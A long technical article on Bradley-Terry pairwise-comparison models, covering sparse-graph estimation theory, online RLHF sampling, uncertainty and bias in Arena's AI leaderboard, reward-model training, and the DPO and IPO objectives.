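Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao proved uniform consistency in 1999 for tournaments in which every pair is compared the same number of times. For n items, this takes at least n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 50 million for 10,000 items. Later researchers studied how many pairs an analyst could leave out. The usual model for which pairs are compared is the Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which each pair has the same probability q of being compared, independently of the others.

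There is a limit to how small q can be. An item has no opponents with probability about e^(−nq), so about n e^(−nq) items have none. This number is 1 when q = ln n / n, which gives each item about ln n opponents. If q is a fixed fraction below this threshold, a large graph will almost certainly be disconnected.

Han, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model*, came close to the threshold by proving uniform consistency for bounded weights when q is at least (ln n)³/n. For 10,000 items, this means about 780 opponents each, compared with 9 at the threshold. The main difficulty was that two items in a sparse graph may have no opponent in common, so the proof starts from the item with the most overestimated weight and expands through its opponents, then their opponents, until it reaches more than half the items, all overestimated by a similar factor. Expanding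 the same way from the most underestimated item gives a second set of more than half the items. The two sets must overlap, so the largest and smallest errors are close together. In 2022, Chen, Gao and Zhang reduced the requirement to a constant times ln n / n, which matches the threshold apart from the constant.

The constant matters in practice because a connected graph isn't enough for a finite estimate. If all items are equally good, an item has no losses with probability about e^(−nq/2). At the threshold q = ln n / n, about √n items have no losses, or about 32 out of 1,000. In Han and colleagues' simulations at this threshold, none of the data sets had a finite estimate.

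The estimates can also converge slowly. With q = (ln n)³/n and equal true weights, the largest relative error in any estimated weight averaged 48% for 1,000 items and 32% for 15,000. The weights were measured relative to a reference item, so error in that item's estimate affected all of them.

A wider range of weights makes it more likely that no finite estimate exists. Han and colleagues simulated 500 items, each compared once with about 23 others. There was no finite estimate for 1% of the data sets when the weights were equal, 56% when κ was 22, and 99.8% when κ was 500. With about 56 opponents per item, the share for κ = 500 fell to 6%.

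Their theory has the same pattern. A finite estimate exists with probability approaching 1 if the number of opponents per item, nq, grows faster than κ ln n. Their proof of uniform consistency requires nq to grow faster than κ⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) extends the method to other models. The condition for Thurstone's model contains R e^(R²) instead of the e^(2R) in the Bradley-Terry condition. This term grows much faster because normal noise makes upsets rarer between items with very different scores. Both conditions are sufficient, but fewer comparisons might be enough.

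Real comparison graphs are seldom this uniform. Fang and colleagues note that they often contain clusters and items with very different numbers of comparisons. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* gives a limit for such cases, still assuming a bounded score range. Let r_ij be the effective resistance between items i and j when every comparison has a conductance of 1. If Ng is much larger than (ln n)², then with high probability the error in every estimated gap is at most a constant times

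√(r_ij ln n) + (ln n)² / (Ng).

The first term depends on how well the data connect the two items, and the second on how well the data connect the whole graph. For random graphs, the guarantee holds if each pair's chance of being compared is much larger than (ln n)²/n. It still holds when some pairs have a far higher chance than others, so a league may arrange extra matches within a region.

### Results without a fixed bound

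In large online games, the gap between the best and worst players can grow as more people join, so assuming a fixed κ is unrealistic. Bong and Rinaldo avoid this assumption by weighting each pair in the Laplacian by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other. This gives the Fisher information matrix. Pairs with lopsided odds then count for less, and the gap between two items that are never compared directly matters only through the comparisons that connect them.

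Their first result bounds the probability that no finite estimate exists. If the second-smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is at least 2 ln n / N, the data fail Ford's condition with probability at most 2/√n. When every pair meets equally often, this allows κ to grow with n, as long as it grows more slowly than n / ln n.

Bong and Rinaldo's second result limits the error, under a somewhat stronger condition on the matrix. They illustrate it with items whose scores are evenly spaced, where each item is compared only with those within W places of it in the ranking. If 100 items cover a score range of 10 and W is 10, the scores of compared items differ by at most about 1. As in the earlier chain example, small steps connect distant items, but here there are many overlapping chains. The earlier guarantee, as Bong and Rinaldo restate it, contains a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, because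 it uses the full score range. Their result replaces that factor with e², or about 7.4.

Both guarantees also contain the factor n³ / (TW³), where T is the number of comparisons per compared pair. A smaller W makes each comparison more informative but connects the graph less well, so an intermediate W is best.

This result is consistent with the proof that the worst-case average error is infinite without a bound. Bong and Rinaldo's guarantee holds with high probability, so it doesn't have to cover the rare data sets in which every favorite wins. They also measure errors on a scale that grows like a square root when errors are large, which makes the guarantee weaker for large errors.

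A simulation tested the theory with 100 items and five comparisons for each compared pair. As the score range grew, the errors increased at a rate closer to the new formula's prediction than to the earlier one's. Both formulas contain unknown constants, so the simulation could test only how quickly errors grow, not how many comparisons an analyst needs.

To use this design, an organizer has to know roughly where each item ranks before choosing its opponents. In a tournament, the organizer can learn this along the way by matching players with similar current ratings. Bong and Rinaldo leave the theory of such adaptive designs to future work.

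### Learning from human feedback

The same problem arises when developers train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the online version, the model generates new responses, people compare them, and the developers use the results to update the model. They want a model whose average reward is within a small amount ε of the best possible.

Many methods compare a response from the current model with one from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before this training began. As the current model improves, its responses win almost every time, and the comparisons no longer show which of them are best. In the earlier example of responses with rewards of 7, 5 and 0, if the response with reward 0 comes from the reference model, telling the other two apart at two standard errors takes about 900 comparisons of each with the reference response, but fewer than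 ten comparisons directly between the two.

Earlier proofs converted errors in preference probabilities into errors in rewards. This conversion can multiply the errors by about e^(Rmax), where Rmax is the largest allowed gap between rewards. The number of comparisons that the proofs guaranteed would be enough therefore grew exponentially with Rmax. Chen and colleagues (2025) report that every earlier guarantee for online training had this problem, and that some researchers had suspected it was unavoidable.

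Their solution, called SE-POPO, replaces the reference model as training proceeds:

1. Start with the original model as the "sampler", which supplies the second response in every comparison.
2. Train a new model on comparisons between its own responses and the sampler's. The training objective includes a bonus for models that are expected to beat the sampler often, which encourages them to try uncertain responses.
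3. Make the new model the sampler and train again from the original model. Repeat for about Rmax rounds.

Each round needs to improve the sampler by only a fixed amount. If the sampler is far below the best possible model, the best model would beat it nearly every time, so a new model with almost as high a win rate must also be clearly better than the sampler. Once the sampler is good enough that new responses are rarely more than 1 above it in reward, a small loss in win rate means only a small loss in reward. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss in reward is then at most 20 Rmax times the loss in win rate, whereas earlier proofs had a factor that grew exponentially with Rmax.

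The resulting guarantee requires a number of comparisons proportional to

d Rmax⁷ / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features that describe a preference.

The improved guarantee grows polynomially with Rmax rather than exponentially, but this may not help at realistic reward ranges. Ignoring all other factors, Rmax⁷ is larger than e^(Rmax) until Rmax reaches about 21.5, where the worst response would beat the best about once in two billion comparisons. At Rmax = 10, Rmax⁷ is 10 million and e^(Rmax) is about 22,000. If the earlier guarantee grew like e^(2Rmax) instead, the two would be equal at an Rmax of about 6.6.

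The proof also makes strong assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward function must be among the candidates. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are a linear function of known features, although Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to more general models. The best model also can't be too far from the original one, so the original must give the best responses more than a vanishingly small probability.

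An experiment with direct preference optimization supports updating the sampler. One version drew both responses from the latest model, and the other always drew one from the original model. Between the second and third rounds of training, the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 with the updated sampler, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 with the fixed one. (The paper's table swaps the two final figures, but the text and the main results support this order.) The final win rates against the original model were much closer, at 91.2% and 89.4%. Once a model wins nearly every comparison, its win rate hardly reflects further improvement.

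The gains from the full method were modest. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds and compared their method with direct preference optimization and XPO, an earlier method that also encourages exploration. A reward model replaced human judges.

| Test | Direct preference optimization | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, prompts like those in training | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
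| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 with its own judge, corrected for length | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |

The experiments used a simplified training objective because the full one, which requires generating new responses at every step, was too slow. They also didn't vary the reward range, so they don't test whether the number of comparisons grows polynomially with Rmax.

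## Ranking competitors and AI models

Sorting items by their fitted scores ranks them, but the ranks are usually less certain than the scores. An item's rank depends on the errors in other items' scores as well as its own, and where many scores are close together, a small error can move an item past dozens of others. This particularly affects public leaderboards that rank AI models by people's votes, because the leading models' scores differ by only a few points.

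### How uncertain ranks are

The company Arena runs the best-known of these leaderboards and reports two kinds of rank. A model's raw rank is its place when Arena sorts the models by score. Its rank spread runs from the best to the worst place it could have, given every model's confidence interval. The model's best place is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its interval. Its worst place is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its interval.

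The table gives five of the models that Arena listed on November 18, 2026.

| Raw rank | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| 24 | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9 to 50 |
| 100 | 1439 ± 4 | 51,180 | 87 to 117 |

Arena estimates the score of the model in 100th place to within 4 points, but the model's rank spread still covers 31 places because 37 models have scores in the same range, between 1440 and 1460.

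Rank spreads are too conservative for comparing two particular models. If two scores each have an interval of ±5, the intervals overlap until the gap between the scores reaches 10. But if the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the interval for the gap is only about ±7, and a gap of 8 is statistically significant.

The rank spreads may be too narrow for the list as a whole. *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind LMArena's leaderboards, calculates each model's interval separately. In its published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1124.07 with a variance of 10.85, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which is the usual 95% interval for a single number. With more than 400 models, about 20 such intervals should miss the true score, and a miss for any nearby model can make a model's rank spread wrong.

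The same code can rank basketball teams. A National Basketball Association team plays 82 regular-season games, so its score would have an interval of about ±75 Elo points even if its opponents' scores were known exactly. But a team that wins 75% of its games is over 400 points ahead of one that wins 20%, so a season clearly separates the best teams from the worst. Arena's intervals are far narrower, but its leading models are also much closer together in score.

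### How Arena collects votes

The leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. A visitor typed a prompt, received answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. The site then revealed the models' names. In its first year, the site gathered over two million votes on more than 150 models. The project later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. By November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes.

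The basic design is the same today. LMArena counts only votes cast before the voter learns the models' names. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). The company also removes votes where an answer reveals which model wrote it, and votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

Since May 2026, some votes have come from people who didn't set out to compare models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment that turns 10% of ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. These votes tend to involve longer and harder prompts, so including them changes both what the score measures and its precision.

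### What a gap between two scores means

Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes because the method is well tested for pairwise comparisons, fast to compute and easy to extend. It puts the scores on an Elo-like scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

On November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, was second with 1,520. The 7-point gap gives Carbon a win probability of

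1 / (1 + 10^(−7/400)) = 0.510.

Carbon should therefore win about 51 times in 100. Its 34-point lead over the model in 15th place gives it a 0.549 probability of winning. Against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, the probability is 0.782.

Even the 51% is uncertain. Four days earlier, the intervals for Carbon and Argon were ±10 and ±5. If their errors are independent, the interval for the gap is about ±11, so Carbon's probability of winning could be between 49% and 53%. A 7-point gap would typically be two standard errors from zero only after about 9,900 direct votes between the two models.

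Arena used to calculate its intervals with the bootstrap, which refits the Bradley-Terry model to many random samples of the votes. It now uses a much faster formula. The results are close to a simple estimate. For a model with m votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of the score is about 2/√m, so the 95% interval is about ±681/√m Elo points, and halving it takes four times as many votes. This estimate gives ±10.4 for Carbon's 4,273 votes and ±4.7 for Argon's 20,779.

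### Ties

Voters can also call two answers equally good or equally bad. Arena publishes a version of the leaderboard that excludes these ties. Carbon has 3,309 votes on that version and 4,273 with ties included, so about 23% of its votes were ties.

The simplest treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side. Alternatively, the model can give ties their own probability. Fang and colleagues mention two standard ways to do this, one by Rao and Kupper from 1967 and one by Davidson from 1970. In Davidson's model,

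P(i wins) = w_i / (w_i + w_j + ν√(w_i w_j)),

and the probability of a tie is ν√(w_i w_j) divided by the same total. The number ν sets how common ties are. For example, ν = 2/3 gives two equal items a 25% chance of a tie. When one side does win, the odds are still w_i / w_j, so an analyst can drop the ties without biasing the scores.

In Rao and Kupper's model, an item wins only if it beats its opponent by a clear margin. The model takes the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula and multiplies the opponent's weight by a number θ greater than 1, which leaves some probability for ties. With θ = 5/3, two equal items have a 25% chance of tying.

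The two models differ more when the items are unequal. For weights of 10 and 1, these settings give a 16% chance of a tie in Davidson's model and 9% in Rao and Kupper's. In Rao and Kupper's model, the odds among the decisive votes are about 15 to 1, so dropping the ties would exaggerate the gap between the weights.

Carbon was 249 points ahead of Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, on Arena's main leaderboard, which includes ties, and 356 points ahead on the leaderboard without them. The gap was 30% smaller with ties, which is roughly what we would expect if the main leaderboard counts them as half-wins. Under Davidson's model, counting ties this way shrinks small gaps by about the share of votes that are ties. That share was 23% for Carbon and 34% for Llama 3 70B.

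The order hardly changed, and both leaderboards had the same top eight models. But the probabilities have different meanings. The 249-point gap corresponds to an expected score of 81%, counting a tie as half a win, while the 356-point gap means Carbon should win 89% of decisive votes.

### Length and other features of style

People may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced "style control", which adjusts for an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The adjustment adds these features to the Bradley-Terry formula. For a single feature x, such as length,

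p_ij = σ(s_i − s_j + v(x_i − x_j)),

where x_i and x_j are the lengths of the two answers in that comparison. The coefficient v measures how much voters favor length, and the program estimates it together with the scores. With several features, each has its own coefficient.

Suppose one model wins 60% of its comparisons with another, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. If its answers are always longer and the extra length adds 0.30 to its log-odds of winning, the gap adjusted for length is 0.11. Its expected win rate with answers of equal length would then be 53%.

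When LMSYS introduced the adjustment, the ranking on hard prompts changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place with a version of ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

The program can separate length from quality only because each model's answers vary in length. If one model always wrote 500 words and another always wrote 200, comparing them wouldn't reveal whether people preferred the first model or just longer answers. The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality, since an answer may be long because it is thorough. An adjusted score estimates how a model would do if style were equal, which isn't the same as how much people like its answers.

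The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard after noticing that style had different effects there.

Arena uses the same method to correct other biases. In the comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats, voters favored the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias, as a sports analyst adds a term for home advantage.

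### Private testing

The most prominent criticism of the leaderboard is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025). It reports that companies tested models privately and published selected scores, that developers of proprietary models received much more of the arena's data than developers of open ones, and that the organizers retired many models without telling their developers. It argues that the extra data lets companies tailor their models to the leaderboard and that the retirements make the rankings less reliable.

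Publishing only the best score from several variants can raise a model's score even if every variant is equally good. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points. The best of five identical variants will score about 13 points too high on average, and the best of ten about 17. On the leaderboard of November 22, 17 extra points would lift the model in 15th place to 5th. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this selection, because they are calculated as if the published score were the only one.

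Chess tournaments avoid this problem because each player enters once and all the games count. Arena still lets companies test several variants before release and withdraw an unreleased model partway through testing. But once tests of a public model begin, the company can't stop them, and Arena publishes the score.

In September 2025, Arena began to mark scores from tests before a model's release as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. This largely solves the problem of lucky scores, because luck in the first votes doesn't carry over to new ones. Even if the original 1,000 votes stay in the calculation, 9,000 new ones would reduce an average error of 17 points to about 2. New votes wouldn't remove an advantage from choosing a variant that voters really prefer.

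Arena also still shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models, so companies that test more models can learn more about what voters like. Arena argues that companies can't prepare for the test, however many variants they run, because around 70% of each month's prompts are new. This is a good argument against memorizing answers, but a weaker one against learning voters' general tastes, such as a preference for a friendly tone, which may apply equally to new prompts. Style control adjusts only for the features that Arena measures.

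### Unequal sampling

Arena compares some pairs of models more often than others, because it shows new and leading models more and retires older ones. Its policy guarantees that at least 20% of comparisons will be between public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased model.

If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, unequal sampling makes some scores less precise but doesn't bias them in large samples. If it is wrong, the ranking can depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose AI model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, all three get the same score. But if A and B are compared 1,000 times and the other pairs 100 times each, the fitted scores rank A first, C second and B last. If B and C are the pair compared 1,000 times, B ranks first instead.

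Arena addresses this by giving votes different weights in the fit, and says the scores therefore "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities. In the example, making each pair count equally would restore the three-way tie. But no weighting can make up for pairs that have no votes. Once Arena retires a model, voters can't compare it directly with later ones, so its rank relative to them depends entirely on chains of other comparisons and on the Bradley-Terry formula. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, which addresses the complaint about secrecy but doesn't supply the missing comparisons.

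### How few votes can change first place

A leader with a narrow margin can lose first place if an analyst removes a tiny share of the votes. The effect of each vote follows from the likelihood. Removing a win that the model had probability p of getting lowers its score by about

(1 − p) / I,

where I is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the model's comparisons.

On November 18, Carbon, with 4,273 votes, was 4 Elo points ahead of Argon. If Carbon's typical probability of winning was 0.55, removing one win would lower its score by about 0.07 points. Removing about 55 wins, fewer than one in 100,000 of the votes on the leaderboard, would then drop it from first place.

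Leaderboards for a single language can be even more fragile. On the French leaderboard in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the leader had 377 votes, an interval of ±33 and a rank spread from 1 to 23. It was 7 points ahead, and by the same calculation, removing eight or nine of its wins would have put it second.

Carbon's lead was already well within the margin of error, so first place was uncertain even with every vote counted. The removed votes would also have to be chosen for their effect, since removing 55 at random would change almost nothing. Deliberate manipulation is a greater concern, because about 45 false votes against Carbon would have had the same effect as removing the 55 wins, if Arena's filters had missed them.

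### Rankings that don't assume the Bradley-Terry model

Instead of fitting the Bradley-Terry model, an analyst can first decide what a ranking should measure and then estimate it directly. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, do this for a broad family of scores that can be calculated from the preference probabilities. Three examples are:

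- **Borda score:** a model's average probability of beating each of the others.
- **Bradley-Terry projection:** the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds of all the pairs, by least squares. If every pair counts equally, this amounts to averaging each model's log-odds against the others.
- **Rank Centrality:** the share of time that a random walker spends at each model when it tends to move toward winners.

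They can disagree about which model is best. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 90% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.055 |
| Bradley-Terry projection | 0.87 | 1.40 | −2.26 |
| Rank Centrality | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

A beats both B and C and comes first by two of the measures. The projection puts B first because log-odds grow quickly near certainty, so B's 99% win rate against C outweighs its losses to A. An ordinary maximum likelihood fit with equal numbers of comparisons would put A first, since it ranks models by total wins. So when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, two ways of fitting it can produce different winners.

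The method of Frauen and colleagues estimates any of these scores in three steps:

1. Train a machine learning model to predict, from the prompt, how people would vote on each pair.
2. Calculate the ranking scores from the predictions and average them over the prompts.
3. Correct the result with the real votes. Each correction is the difference between a vote and its prediction, and it counts for more if the pair is rarely compared or strongly affects the score.

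Without the third step, errors in the predictions would carry over into the ranking. Frauen and colleagues tested the estimates with and without the correction on artificial data, where the true scores were known. Coverage is how often the 95% intervals contained the true scores. These are the results for 1,000 examples.

| Score | Error without correction | Error with correction | Coverage without | Coverage with |
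|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.38 | 0.15 | 17% | 94% |
| Bradley-Terry projection | 0.62 | 0.25 | 9% | 90% |
| Rank Centrality | 0.52 | 0.27 | 12% | 91% |

The correction made the intervals far more trustworthy, though not perfect. For the Bradley-Terry projection, coverage was only 85% with 2,000 examples.

Another test varied how far the artificial data departed from the Bradley-Terry model. When the model was exactly right, a method that assumed it had the smallest error, because the assumption adds information. The corrected projection, which is more flexible, was less precise in that case but did better when the model was wrong.

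On real votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 32,980 prompts and 20 models, all three scores gave rankings largely consistent with an earlier published ranking. The Bradley-Terry projection differed from it the most. Nobody knows the true ranking of these models, so the differences don't show which score is best.

Frauen and colleagues also derive a rule for choosing which votes to collect. It favors pairs that people disagree about and that strongly affect the ranking. It gave a lower average error than random selection for all three scores, but the differences for the Borda score and the projection were small compared with the uncertainty across runs.

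The method still needs some votes on every pair, and it becomes unstable when a pair is very unlikely to be compared. It also assumes that, for a given prompt, whether a vote is missing does not depend on what the vote would have been. This assumption would fail if, for example, people tended to skip voting when they disliked both answers.

A similar approach could help with votes cast by AI. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which ranks new models using a reward model trained on past votes (*Product Changelog*, 2026). Arena combines these automatic votes with human ones, labels the scores and updates them once enough people have voted. The automatic votes produce a ranking in under an hour, but if the reward model misjudges a new model, more automatic votes will only make the wrong score look more precise. Frauen and colleagues instead use an AI judge's verdict as one input to their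 predictions and correct the result with human votes. In their simulations, better judges reduced the error.

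## Training reward models from comparisons

Arena's leaderboard ranks a few hundred AI systems from millions of votes. Developers train reward models on far sparser data, because the items are responses to prompts and people compare most of them only once. Developers also need scores for responses that nobody has written yet.

### Predicting scores from text

Sun and colleagues contrast ranking AI systems with training reward models. An earlier version of the Arena data had 130 AI systems and 1.7 million votes, so each system took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. A typical data set for a reward model has half as many comparisons as responses. If every response had its own free score, the comparison graph would consist of separate pairs, each with an undefeated winner, so the scores would have no finite estimates and no common scale.

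The way out is to calculate the scores from features of the items. In 1973 the statistician Springall made each score a weighted sum of known features, which turns the Bradley-Terry model into a logistic regression on the differences between two items' features. A reward model works the same way, except that a neural network learns the features. Developers take a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and add a layer that turns the network's internal representation of the text, a long list of numbers h, into a single score:

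s = a·h + b,

where a is a list of coefficients and b is a constant. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), such models range from 350 million parameters to about 70 billion, and the larger ones generally do better on new data.

Some data sets contain more than one comparison per prompt. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT project had people rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are closely related, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together. The researchers instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaged their losses.

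### The loss and its gradient

Let s_c be the reward of the response that a person chose and s_r the reward of the one they rejected, and let d = s_c − s_r. The loss is the log loss of that comparison,

−ln σ(d) = ln(1 + e^(−d)),

averaged over the data. Its derivative with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to any parameter θ of the network is therefore

−(1 − σ(d)) × ∂(s_c − s_r)/∂θ.

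The factor 1 − σ(d) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer, and it sets how strongly the pair affects training.

| Gap d | Loss | Factor 1 − σ(d) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Once the model ranks a pair correctly with a gap of 6, that pair has about 1/200 of the influence of a pair it scores equally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes this as implicit hard-example mining, because training concentrates on the pairs that the model hasn't learned. But mislabeled pairs also look hard. If an annotator mislabeled an easy pair, the factor is close to 1, and the mistake affects the network about as strongly as any pair can.

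The second part of the gradient, ∂(s_c − s_r)/∂a for the coefficients a in the final layer, equals h_c − h_r, the difference between the two responses' representations. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that two responses with similar representations therefore produce a small update even if the model ranks them wrongly. This is a problem for code and mathematics, where a correct answer and a wrong one may differ by a single line. Among the RewardBench categories, reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the smallest gradients.

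Their fix multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of the average distance between representations to that pair's own distance. They tested it on two small language models and two data sets of 80,000 pairs each, and report gains of more than 5% on RewardBench's reasoning category. The method assumes that one response in a close pair is really better than the other. If two responses are close because they are equally good, the method gives more weight to an essentially random label.

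### A free constant for every prompt

The constant b cancels in s_c − s_r, so comparisons can't determine it. The same is true of any amount that depends only on the prompt. Suppose three poems have rewards of 1, 2 and 4, and three answers to a mathematics question have rewards of 6, 7 and 9. Adding 5 to every poem's reward wouldn't change any predicted preference between two poems. If people only compared responses to the same prompt, the data contain no evidence that the mathematics answers are better than the poems.

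A single network scores all the prompts, so in practice each prompt does get a particular constant. But these constants depend on how the network happens to generalize, so a developer who discards every response with a reward below 3 may mostly be discarding responses to certain kinds of prompt. Comparing two chatbots by their average reward is safer, provided both answer the same prompts, because the constants then cancel.

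The constants also don't affect which chatbot is best, since a chatbot can't choose its prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove this for the usual training objective in *Direct Preference Optimization*. When using this objective, they and others shift the rewards to average zero to make training less noisy.

Comparing responses to different prompts would determine the constants, but Sun and colleagues recommend it because these responses differ more in quality on average. Two responses from the same chatbot to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators often pick the worse one. In one of their examples, with normally distributed rewards, only 67.5% of the labels are right, and doubling the spread of the rewards raises this to 77.8%. In their experiments, pairs drawn from different prompts produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt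 were similar.

However, the preference labels came from a large existing reward model. If that model was trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, its comparisons across prompts partly reflect arbitrary constants. People might also find it hard to compare how good a sonnet is as a sonnet with how good a recipe is as a recipe.

### Direct preference optimization

After training a reward model, developers usually use it to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. They want the chatbot to get high rewards but stay close to the model it started from, because the reward model is only reliable for text similar to its training data.

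For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the chatbot gives response y, and π₀(y) the probability under the starting model. The usual objective is the average, over the chatbot's own responses, of

s(y) − λ ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The number λ, which Rafailov and colleagues call β, sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

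The best chatbot under this objective has a simple formula,

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(s(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for the reward:

s(y) = λ ln(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + λ ln Z.

Substituting this into the objective leaves λ ln Z minus λ times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π = π*.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, puts this expression for the reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. Z depends only on the prompt, so it is another of the constants that cancel, and the loss becomes

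−ln σ(λ ln(π(c) / π₀(c)) − λ ln(π(r) / π₀(r))),

where c is the chosen response and r the rejected one. Nothing in it requires a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Developers can adjust the chatbot directly until its own probabilities explain the comparisons.

DPO makes a response's weight proportional to (π/π₀)^λ. If people prefer one response at odds of 3 to 1 and λ is 0.1, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has to rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. For a response of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), this requires each token to become only about 5.6% more probable.

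Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on language models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO was better than reinforcement learning at controlling the sentiment of text, and matched or improved on it in summarization and single-turn dialogue. The factor 1 − σ(d) was important because a simpler method without it, which raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones, could make the model's text degenerate.

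### When one response always wins

If every label for a pair favors the same response, no finite gap between the two rewards minimizes the loss on that pair. Most pairs in a preference data set have only one label, so this condition holds for them.

The gap d grows slowly, though. If training could adjust d directly, it would grow at a rate proportional to 1 − σ(d), which is roughly e^(−d) for large gaps. Growing from 0 to 10 would then take about 150 times as long as growing from 0 to 5. Lambert notes that developers most often train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting. The network also shares its parameters across all the pairs, so if annotators disagree about similar responses, their opposing labels limit the gap.

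Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that one-sided labels are a more serious problem for DPO. If everyone prefers y to y′, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap. The formula for π* then gives y′ a probability of zero whatever the value of λ, so the penalty that should keep the chatbot close to its starting model has no effect on this pair. Labels can be one-sided even when the preference isn't unanimous. If 80% of people prefer y, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single annotator always produces a one-sided record.

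They suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids this because the reward model fits the data imperfectly. Its rewards stay finite, so the penalty still works. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

A second argument is that maximizing Bradley-Terry rewards may be the wrong goal. It means maximizing log-odds, and raising a preference probability from 0.990 to 0.996 adds about as much to the log-odds as raising it from 0.50 to 0.73. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues doubt that a developer should value these two improvements equally.

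Their remedy, identity preference optimization or IPO, maximizes the probability of winning instead of the log-odds, with the same KL penalty. Rewards then lie between 0 and 1, so no pair can overwhelm the penalty. Let h be the change in the log of the two responses' probability ratio, compared with the starting model. Each comparison enters the loss in both orders, once with a target of 1/λ for the winner and once with a target of 0 for the loser:

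(h − 1/λ)² + h².

This loss is smallest at h = 1/(2λ), so training widens the gap until it reaches that size and narrows it if it goes further.

The table shows how much each method multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving the first of two responses instead of the second. It sets λ to 1 and assumes that these are the only two responses and appear equally often in the data.

| Share who prefer the first | DPO | IPO |
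|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.11 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.35 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.63 |
| 100% | no limit | 1.65 |

For λ = 0.1, each number is raised to the tenth power, which makes IPO's largest factor 148. IPO's factors for 99% and 100% are nearly the same. This is sensible if the difference is an accident of having few labels, but less attractive if the remaining 1% is a real chance that the response is harmful, because the step from 99% to 99.9% is large in log-odds.

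The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that a small synthetic experiment by IPO's inventors confirmed that DPO is prone to overfitting and that IPO can avoid it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes the difference to IPO's squared loss, which discourages the chatbot's probability ratios from moving too far from the starting model's. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that, for a model linear in its features, IPO amounts to linear regression, which has a finite solution.

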